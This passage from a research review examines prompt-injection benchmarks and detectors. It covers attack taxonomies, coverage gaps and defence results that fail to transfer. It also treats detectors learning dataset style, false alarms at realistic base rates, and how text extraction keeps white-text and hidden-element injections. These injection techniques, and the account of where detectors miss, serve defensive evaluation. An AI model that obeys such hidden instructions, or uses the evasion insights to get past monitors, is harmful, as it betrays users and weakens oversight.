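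Damianakis and Psounis checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required adding a seventh class to their six, although 709 of those categories described something other than construction, such as the attacker's goal. They don't claim that six is the final number. They did the mapping themselves, so the check is useful but not independent.

### How the templates got their labels

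Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 templates from the merged set. What they call the curated part contains 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their messages in response to its defences.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, labelled each template separately and quoted the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the template exactly. The first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or the source of each template. The author and the model agreed 97.7% of the time on whether a template belonged to a given class, and they chose the same full set of classes for 87% of templates. They chose the same set of the 34 finer techniques within the classes for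 only 56% of templates.

The class labels therefore seem good enough for comparing datasets. But no second person labelled the sample, so we don't know how often two people would agree. The model also labelled somewhat more text as obfuscation and social engineering than the author did, which matters for the comparison with live attackers below.

### Two to four classes in the common benchmarks

This table shows the percentage of templates in each source that belong to each class. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of the templates belong to it.

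| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
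| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

ASB is by far the largest of the five named benchmarks, but its coverage is among the narrowest because its 2,000 templates combine five wrappers with 400 tool names. AgentDojo's count of four classes is generous, because its obfuscation figure comes from only three templates, which pass tool arguments as data, and most published runs use only the default wrapper, which belongs to three classes.

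Other collections are broader. The templates in *PIArena* cover five of the six classes, and 57% of the templates involve output coercion. CyberSecEval and a set from Greshake and colleagues' 2023 work on indirect injection cover all six, but they contain only 154 and 20 templates respectively.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different schemes. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) crossed four attacker targets with six types of technique, and found that InjecAgent's 1,054 cases and AgentDojo's original 629 fill the same two of the 24 cells. The grid has a single column for all indirect injection, so a benchmark devoted to indirect injection could fill at most four cells. The overlap matters more, because using both benchmarks covers no more of the grid than using one. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) also found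 that most of the nine benchmarks it examined cover a small part of its nine-dimensional scheme.

A benchmark that includes a class of attack may still cover only a small part of it. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to turn each curated template into a list of numbers meant to represent its rhetorical strategy, then grouped templates with similar numbers into ten clusters. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark and 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark evidently has a strong style, so one benchmark's social engineering templates may be a poor substitute for another's.

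### Templates beside the texts of live attackers

The curated and competition templates, shown in the last two rows of the table, differ most in three classes. Structural spoofing appears in 35% of the curated templates and 76% of the competition templates, obfuscation in 5% and 69%, and social engineering in 29% and 67%. About 77% of the curated templates use only one or two classes, whereas 77% of the competition templates use three or more.

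Correcting for the model's over-labelling lowers the competitors' figures to 63% for obfuscation and 59% for social engineering. All three differences keep the same direction.

ASB has a larger effect on the comparison because it supplies 43% of the curated templates and has no social engineering. Without ASB, about half of the curated templates use social engineering, which is fairly close to the competitors' share. Obfuscation rises only to about 9%, still far below the competitors' share. AgentDojo uses more structural spoofing and social engineering than the competitors did, so the main technique missing from an AgentDojo score is obfuscation.

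These data can't show that the defences caused the difference, though it makes sense that people facing a detector would disguise their text. Damianakis and Psounis pooled templates from several scenarios and levels of defence, all from one competition about email. Their sample also over-represents submissions that got the assistant to call its email tool. The percentages describe what competitors tried, which may not be what worked, as only 1.4% of distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their objective.

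The percentages describe the contents of public datasets, as Damianakis and Psounis stress, rather than attacks in the real world. None of the thirteen disclosed exploits used more than three classes, and their wording resembles that of the benchmarks more than the competition entries' wording does.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks include extra obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion. Their evidence best supports adding obfuscation. Scenario framing was less common among the competitors than in the curated set (4% against 14%), so its absence from AgentDojo may not matter much.

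### What happens to defences on unfamiliar attacks

Gaps in coverage would be harmless if a defence that stops one kind of wrapper usually stopped the others. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested this with a benchmark at three levels of difficulty. The easy level repeats known attacks, with one task per prompt. The medium level adds wordings missing from earlier benchmarks, such as impersonated roles and emotional appeals. The hard level mixes old and new wordings in prompts with several tasks.

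DataSentinel, a detector trained against simulated attackers, made no errors at the easy level. At the medium level it missed 55% of attacks and flagged 40% of clean prompts, and at the hard level it missed 28% of attacks and flagged every clean prompt. PromptArmor missed 4%, 12% and 35% of attacks at the three levels. SecAlign missed 60% of attacks even on DataSentinel's original benchmark.

The exact rates are hard to trust. Wang and colleagues report that DataSentinel missed 67% of attacks across the whole benchmark, which cannot be an average of the three levels because it is higher than the rate at any of them. They also report that four prompting defences flagged every clean prompt at the medium level while missing 88% to 99% of attacks, which is worse than guessing. Prompting defences don't label prompts, so the conversion into error rates may have caused this. Wang and colleagues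 built the benchmark alongside their own defence, which outperforms the others on it.

*PIArena*, from a separate group, shows a similar lack of transfer. It runs the same defences on several benchmarks, including WASP, a test for web agents. PISanitizer is a filter that removes suspect text, and SecAlign++ is a later version of SecAlign. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
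|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 29 | 42 | 40 | 37 |
| DataSentinel | 0 | 2 | 32 | 39 | 25 |
| PromptGuard | 0 | 0 | 22 | 28 | 2 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| PromptArmor | 31 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 37 |
| PISanitizer | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 38 |
| SecAlign++ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

DataSentinel stopped every attack on Open-Prompt-Injection but had almost no effect on AgentDyn. PromptArmor was weak on Open-Prompt-Injection and strong on AgentDojo, so a developer choosing between the two defences would pick a different one depending on the benchmark. PISanitizer had low attack success rates on every benchmark except WASP, where it made no difference.

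Some of the low ASRs came with a large drop in completed user tasks. With PromptArmor, the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn fell from 56% to 6%. SecAlign++ has the most consistent ASRs in the table, but it reduced the share completed on AgentDojo from 52% to 19%.

The agents also ran on different models, all from 2024 or 2025, which explains some of the variation. InjecAgent used Llama 3.1 8B, AgentDojo and AgentDyn used GPT-4o, and Open-Prompt-Injection used a small Qwen model. But AgentDojo and AgentDyn shared both a model and a wrapper, and PIGuard's ASR was still 15% on one and 4% on the other, so something besides the wrapper must matter too, such as the payload or the surrounding document.

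A conspicuous wrapper can make an attack easier to stop. *PIArena* has thirteen datasets of its own, with payloads that an LLM wrote to suit each document, such as a phishing link or a false notice that the user's subscription has expired. Without a defence, the bare payloads succeeded 56% of the time on average, and adding the Combined Attack wrapper raised this to 72%. But on SQuAD v2, one of these datasets, PromptGuard let through 24% of the bare attacks and none of the wrapped ones. With PISanitizer, the average attack success rate was 11% without the wrapper and 4% with it. Testing only with the wrapped attack, because it is stronger when there is no defence, would make both defences look better than they are.

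Other attacks contain no instruction. *PIArena* tested false statements planted in documents that a model consults to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence, 81% with PIGuard and 82% with PromptArmor. Attention Tracker, another detector, cut the rate to 1%, but with it in place the model completed none of its ordinary tasks on that dataset. Adding more wrappers to a benchmark would not reveal this weakness, because the attack has no instruction to wrap.

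### Why more cases do not replace more wrappers

Suppose a benchmark has $T$ wrappers and runs $m$ cases with each. Write the result of case $j$ with wrapper $i$, which is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ASR over all the wrappers that attackers might use, $a_i$ is how far wrapper $i$ lies above or below that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation from case to case. Let $s_T$ be the standard deviation of $a_i$, which is the spread between wrappers, and $s_e$ the standard deviation of $e_{ij}$. The benchmark averages over $T$ wrappers but over $Tm$ cases, so the variance of its mean ASR is

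$$\frac{s_T^2}{T} + \frac{s_e^2}{Tm}$$

Adding cases to each wrapper reduces only the part that depends on $s_e$, so reducing the part that depends on $s_T$ requires more wrappers.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has four wrappers with 200 cases each, an average ASR of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points between wrappers. The total variance of a yes-or-no result at 50% is 0.25. The wrappers account for $0.2^2 = 0.04$ of it, which leaves 0.21 for $s_e^2$. The variance of the mean is then $0.04/4 + 0.21/800 \approx 0.0103$, so the standard error is about 10 points. Treating all 800 cases as independent would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/800}$, or 1.8 points.

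The same assumptions give these standard errors for other designs:

| Wrappers | Cases with each | Total cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 20.1 points |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10.0 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.6 points |

Running ten times as many cases with the same four wrappers barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 800 cases over forty wrappers cuts it by almost two-thirds. The error is largest with one wrapper, as in most AgentDojo runs, and it can't be estimated from the results because they don't show the variation between wrappers.

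*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses the same problem as an effective sample size, which is the number of cases divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per wrapper and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases with the same wrapper. In the four-wrapper example, $\rho = 0.04/0.25 = 0.16$, so the divisor is about 33 and the 800 cases give about as much information as 24 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the results within a group were perfectly correlated, each group would count as a single observation.

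The 20-point spread is an assumption, but real differences can be that large. In *PIArena*, the average ASR without a defence was 56% for the bare payload, 72% for the Combined Attack and 99% for an attack that an LLM kept revising. The standard deviation of these three figures is about 22 points, but three attacks are too few to estimate a spread well, and the revised attack is not a fixed wrapper. The spread could also be much larger, given the 70-point gap between CAISI's new attack and the best existing one.

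Researchers can correct error bars for shared wrappers, but the usual corrections are unreliable with only four wrappers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated grouped questions and found that standard intervals could fail even after adjustment, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct intervals at every sample size tested.

Cases also share payloads and user tasks, which the formula leaves out, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The formula treats the wrappers as a random sample of those attackers might use, which they are not, and no error bar accounts for that.

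This matters only if the score is meant to apply beyond the benchmark's four wrappers. The small error bar is roughly right for the average ASR on those four. A comparison between two defences may be more precise than either score, because a strong wrapper can raise both ASRs and leave the difference unchanged. But the reversals in *PIArena* show that changing the attacks and tasks can change which defence scores better.

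### The web is repetitive too

Real attackers also reused their wording in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, where 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the injections. A benchmark with a few dozen wrappers might therefore seem realistic enough.

This is largely right for mass web text. Most of the injections in that scan are direct orders to override the model's task. These count as instruction manipulation, the one class that every benchmark covers. A tester could run all 54 wordings and weight them by frequency. The wrappers would then be nearly the whole known population rather than a sample from it, and most of the uncertainty from $s_T$ would disappear. But the tester would have to use the wordings from the web, because forty cases of AgentDojo's default wrapper are no substitute for them, however repetitive the web is.

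The argument does not apply to targeted attacks. The scam advert for "military glasses" disguised its text in several ways that count as obfuscation, which is nearly absent from the common agent benchmarks. The pretext on Zscaler's fake documentation page would count as social engineering, for which ASB, InjecAgent and Open-Prompt-Injection have no templates.

The average over wrappers also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose among them. If four wrappers succeed 25%, 45%, 55% and 75% of the time, the reported ASR is 50%. An attacker who has tried all four will use the one that works 75% of the time, or look for a fifth that works better.

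## Detectors that learn the style of a dataset

Developers use narrow data both to train detectors and to test them. They often pool several public datasets to get enough examples. A detector trained on such a pool can get an almost perfect test score by recognising which dataset each text came from, but this doesn't help it detect a poisoned document from any other source.

### How the source of a text stands in for an attack

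Suppose a developer combines a dataset of 10,000 office emails, all labelled harmless, with a dataset of 10,000 entries from a prompt-injection contest, all labelled as attacks. The emails are long and begin with a subject line. The contest entries are short, and many use the same phrase about ignoring instructions.

Training adjusts the detector until its answers match the labels. In this pool, the presence of a subject line predicts the label perfectly, and this pattern is much easier to learn than the difference between a request to a colleague and an order to the colleague's software. The detector can therefore reach zero errors by treating subject lines as a sign of safety.

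The usual test doesn't reveal the problem. The developer shuffles the pool, trains the detector on four-fifths of it and tests on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every text has been used for testing. But the test texts are also office emails and contest entries, so the subject line predicts their labels just as well, and the detector fails only when someone puts an attack in an email.

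The same point can be written as a formula. For a text $x$ from a pool of datasets $d$,

$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(\text{attack} \mid x, d)$$

The last term is 1 for a dataset that contains only attacks and 0 for one that contains only harmless texts. If every dataset in the pool is one of these two kinds, the sum is the probability that the text came from an attack dataset. A detector can then solve the training problem completely by identifying which dataset each text came from.

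### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include indirect injections, jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include emails from the Enron corpus and general questions to chatbots.

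To build a detector, Fomin ran each text through an LLM, recorded the activations (the numbers computed in one internal layer), and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability of attack. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the detector on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Two password-extraction datasets shared a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds.

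The main measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm.

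| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The Llama-based detector flagged under 1% of the harmless Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had not. Results on attacks were erratic. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama-based detector caught 99% of its attacks and the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none, although the two had looked equally good in cross-validation.

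Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. With the proportions in Fomin's pool, a lookup table that ignored each text and scored it by the share of attacks in its source would have an AUC of about 0.97. An AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned much about attacks. Even on five datasets with a genuine mixture of labels, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average, so single-label datasets are not the only problem.

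### Are the shortcuts to blame?

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts directly. A classifier trained to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from, based on the text's internal features, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. These features evidently contain the information a detector would need to use the shortcut.

To see whether detectors use it, Fomin applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features that are each supposed to represent one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight the detector gives feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

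$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature that tracks attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama and 44% with Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

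But removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A broader intervention, removing the 16 activation directions that best identify the dataset, raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. The signals that identify a text's source seem to overlap with those that identify it as an attack, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

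Part of the gap may also have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset removes its kind of attack from the training data along with its style, and the datasets define attacks differently. The test measures the combined effect, which a buyer of a detector would want to know, but not how much each cause contributes to the loss.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a detector that was trained on standalone prompts and then given emails and tables. It flagged nearly all of the harmless emails and tables. Biswas concluded that the detector was detecting an unfamiliar kind of text rather than injections, and dropped it from the study.

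### What is in the public datasets

HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) clearly shows the disagreement over labels. HiddenLayer develops an injection detector and ends the review by recommending its own services, so it has a commercial interest in public datasets looking inadequate. The review's descriptions of particular datasets are still useful because anyone can download the data and check them.

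The review makes three main complaints. Many datasets are full of old attacks that detectors have already trained on. Some label a request for toxic or politically biased text as an attack even when it involves no attempt to override anything. Others come from hacking contests with an artificial goal, such as getting a model to announce that it has been "PWNED". HiddenLayer warns that a developer who relies on these contest datasets will end up with a detector for that word.

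HiddenLayer criticises several of the datasets in Fomin's pool. It advises against using Mosscap, a password-extraction contest that supplied about a fifth of Fomin's malicious texts, because it is narrow and repetitive. It urges caution with jayavibhav/prompt-injection, which has few attack techniques. Fomin compared accuracy on official test sets with leave-one-dataset-out accuracy for six datasets, and jayavibhav/prompt-injection had the largest gap, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1%.

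HiddenLayer checked its opinions by measuring how often three LLMs refused texts from four of the datasets. HiddenLayer acknowledges that this is a poor test of attack quality, because a model doesn't refuse an attack that succeeds.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Stock phrases can also cause false positives. If "ignore" appears mostly in the attacks, the detector may flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

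In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test set for this problem. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless texts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. An LLM and three human evaluators discarded irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. All four open-source detectors Li and Liu tested flagged more than 40% of the sentences as attacks.

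Newer models raise far fewer false alarms. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, the worst model in that comparison, flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. However, these are general safety classifiers, and a model can have few false alarms because it flags little, in which case it also misses attacks. In a separate test in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), a small version of Qwen3Guard caught only 54% of attacks.

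To correct this, Li and Liu fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged had to reflect a learned bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with those sentences. The retrained detector averaged 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless texts and NotInject.

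*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such remedies carry over to text that people really write. It has 35,000 texts for training and ordinary testing, with all paraphrases of a text kept on the same side of the split, and five further sets to stress-test detectors. One of these five sets contains 1,472 harmless texts about security, prompts or model behaviour. Shire and Kim selected 872 of the texts by topic from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult.

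They tested seven detectors, three of which they had trained themselves. The best of those three, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags.) Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, was 1.2% there. On the difficult harmless texts the rate was much higher, and extra training helped with only one kind:

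| Harmless texts | Flagged before extra training | Flagged after training on 419 more difficult harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Shire and Kim | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The 419 extra texts resembled the ones Shire and Kim had written, so the detector seems to have learned the style of the extra texts. Using fewer of them, down to 100, made no consistent difference to the result on public texts. Shire and Kim did not try adding training examples from the public collections, which is the obvious next step.

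Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. No threshold let any of the three detectors keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public texts. The DeBERTa detector gave about a third of the difficult harmless texts a score above 0.9, so even a threshold of 0.9 would flag them. In a simpler detector based on word counts, "disregard", "system", "tool" and "hidden" all counted strongly towards an attack. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85.

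These are stress tests, and ordinary users write about prompt security much less often. ProtectAI's released detector flagged only 8% of the public texts and had an F1 of 0.90 on the ordinary test, so a false alarm rate of one in three is avoidable.

Le and colleagues tested detectors on a small private set of 770 harmless prompts from real traffic to Singapore's public-service chatbots, along with 159 attacks generated by an automated system. They deliberately included harmless commands that sound like attacks. Going by their precision and recall figures, ProtectAI's detector caught 63 of the attacks and flagged 133 of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5.1, following instructions they wrote, caught 125 and flagged 3. The winning method is their own, and the texts are direct prompts rather than documents. Their figures for Amazon's filter imply that it flagged 767 of the harmless prompts but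 only 59 of the attacks. Reversed labels would explain this pattern, so that result is best ignored.

### New subjects and new formats

Two other stress sets in *PIDS-Bench* change the subject or the format of the text. To change the subject, Shire and Kim combined harmless medical, legal, financial and programming texts with attacks that GPT-4o-mini had written in the vocabulary of each field. A detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller language model, caught at least 99% of the attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 44% in programming. In law it also flagged about 25% of the harmless texts, though this rate varied greatly between training runs. A single score for all four fields would hide the difference between missing attacks in programming and blocking harmless texts in law.

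To change the format, they wrapped texts in JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data), padded them with other text, or added an official-looking prefix. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of the harmless texts after these changes. These texts came from the difficult harmless set, where the rate was already 38%, so the changes don't account for all of the 81%. Still, JSON alone raised the rate to 72%, and agents' tools often return JSON.

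Shire and Kim also found that attacks and harmless texts made from templates were easier to classify than those from outside sources. The DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the template-made part of the ordinary test and 0.983 on the rest, so it fell short of a perfect score by about six times as much on the outside texts.

### Confident mistakes

A developer who installs a detector has to choose a threshold, usually with whatever test data is at hand. To see what happens when the attacks change but the threshold doesn't, Biswas set each of three released detectors to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset called deepset, then ran them on other data. The attacks were emails and tables from BIPIA, an indirect-injection benchmark, with one instruction added at the end of each. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others changed the form of the answer, for example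 by asking for a translation or for emoji. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed and, in the last column, the share of NotInject's harmless sentences that it flagged.

| Detector | Direct prompts (deepset) | Documents, harmful content | Documents, changed output | Jailbreaks | NotInject: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% | 46% |
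| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% | 19% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% | 13% |

All three were good at detecting jailbreaks and bad at detecting instructions that changed the output. They also missed over half the attacks in deepset, the dataset Biswas had used to set the threshold. HiddenLayer describes that dataset as mainly attempts to provoke politically biased speech, so some of these misses may be disagreements over labels.

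Biswas then ran the 210 document injections on two small open models with no other defence. About four in ten worked, and those the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught, so the detectors were not missing only the weak attacks.

Another experiment compared detectors' scores for the same instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document, although being in a document is what makes them indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 scored them near zero in both cases.

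The paper's title refers to the scores on missed attacks. The detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. Much of this follows from the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A miss is by definition a score below the threshold, so the confidence could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the average scores on misses were well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would not catch attacks with scores this low.

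Biswas also argues that calibration, the usual check on such scores, is misleading. A detector is calibrated if, among texts that it scores at 0.2, about a fifth are attacks. On documents with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.062 over all texts, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. A high error on the attacks alone doesn't show that a detector is badly calibrated. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that gave every text a score of 0.07 would have almost no calibration error overall and an error of 0.93 on the attacks. That detector would be useless, which supports Biswas's main point that when attacks are rare, good overall calibration is no evidence that a detector can find them.

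The remedy depends on whether the scores still rank attacks above harmless texts. For instructions that changed the output, ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, so changing the threshold would not have fixed it. A general LLM that Biswas asked to judge the same texts had an AUC of 0.91 but missed 81% of the attacks because its threshold was wrong for this data, so a new threshold would help.

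### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Fomin's pool is 47% malicious, and many of the datasets in HiddenLayer's review are between 37% and 50% malicious. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are attacks, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Recall and the false positive rate can stay the same while precision collapses, because precision also depends on $\pi$.

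In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, $\pi$ was about 1 in 124,000 (9,676 poisoned pages out of 1.2 billion). A detector that caught every poisoned page but had a 1% false positive rate would also flag about 12 million harmless pages. Its precision would be about 0.08%, or one poisoned page in every 1,240 flagged.

| Share of texts that are attacks | Precision with perfect recall and 1% false positives |
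|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test set) | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 124,000 (the web scan) | 0.08% |

Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their DeBERTa detector, using its measured error rates. Its precision fell from 89% when one text in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

The web figure is a lower bound, but even if there were a hundred times as many poisoned pages, more than nine in ten alarms would still be false. An email inbox or a hiring system will have a different rate of poisoned documents, perhaps a much higher one, but nobody has published a good estimate for either. If an agent read 1,000 random web pages a day, this detector would interrupt it about ten times a day and find a poisoned page once every four months, though real agents don't visit pages at random.

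False alarms on the web are also unevenly spread. The 10,674 pages that the phrase search matched by mistake included tutorials, documentation and code examples. An agent researching AI security would meet many more such pages than one booking hotels. With about one false match per 112,000 pages, the search was still far more selective than the imaginary detector, because it looked only for exact phrases. It therefore missed an unknown number of attacks.

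A detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 124,000 for half its alarms to be correct at the rate of injections found on the web. The harmless sets in these benchmarks are too small to measure that. If a detector flags none of NotInject's 339 sentences, its true false positive rate on such sentences could still be as high as 0.9%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A tester would need about 370,000 harmless pages with no false alarms to show a rate below 1 in 124,000.

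## The document around the injected text: length, markup and text extraction

A web page passes through several programs before a model reads it. Any of them can remove an injection, and some keep the injection but remove the evidence that its author hid it. Templated benchmarks mostly skip this processing. A document's page representation is the form in which it reaches the model, such as HTML, extracted text or a screenshot.

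### From the server to the model

An agent reads a page only if the user names it, a link leads to it or a search returns it. Many applications search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) splits the process into three stages. A retriever ranks every document by its relevance to the query, a reranker reorders the top of that list, and the model writes its answer from the documents that remain. A poisoned document has no effect if it is dropped before it reaches the model.

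After the agent chooses a page, the software that fetches it usually discards the HTTP headers, along with any injection in them. Text extraction, in which a program pulls the words from the HTML, largely determines what happens to the rest.

An extractor doesn't normally apply the page's styling, so it treats white text on a white background like any other text. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes other ways to hide words from people but leave them in the document, such as making them fully transparent or placing them far off the visible page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites an attack on PDFs in which an altered font displays different characters from the ones a program extracts.

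*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of text extraction. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers. One was in a visible note, and the others were in an HTML comment, an image's alternative text, a block that browsers don't display, white text and a one-pixel element. Extraction dropped the comment and the alternative text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary text, just like the collection days. Saxton's agents followed none of the instructions. This was one person's test of one system, but the extraction result should hold widely because it follows from how extractors work.

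RAG software cuts long documents into chunks of limited length and searches the chunks separately. *Confundo* (2026) points out that this can break up the poisoned text, and that researchers often tested earlier attacks on documents too short to need cutting. But chunking can help the attacker. If chunks overlap, the same passage appears in more than one and has more chances to be retrieved, as *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes. A chunk may also lose the heading that identified its text as a stranger's comment. If the input is still too long for the model, the software cuts off the end or the call fails.

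The table shows what usually survives, though the details vary with the software.

| Page representation | HTTP headers | HTML comments | Text hidden by styling | Signs that it was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | kept | kept | kept | mostly kept |
| HTML | lost | kept | kept | mostly kept |
| Extracted text | lost | lost | kept | lost |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | lost | lost | partly kept | partly kept |
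| Screenshot | lost | lost | lost | none needed |

The signs are only "mostly kept" in HTML because the styling rules are often in a separate file, in which case the model gets a style's name but not what it does. A snapshot is a structured list of the elements on the page as a browser renders it. It usually leaves out elements that are set not to display, but keeps white text.

### One hundred injections in four representations

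Khodayari and colleagues tested how much the page representation matters. They drew 100 distinct injections from their web corpus, with one page for each. They gave every page to 13 models in four representations and asked for a summary each time, 5,200 runs in total. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Page representation | Injection followed | Run failed |
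|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, while the other groups followed 2.4% to 3.4%. Outside plain text, injections succeeded in only about 30 of 3,900 runs, and about 26 of those successes came from the three small models.

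Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps models recognise hidden text as suspicious, and that plain text lacks this clue. That is plausible, but the representations also differ in length and in which injections they contain. Extraction removes comments and headers, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 injections were present in each representation. If only half remained in plain text, models followed nearly 8% of those they received, and the gap between plain text and raw responses is wider than it looks.

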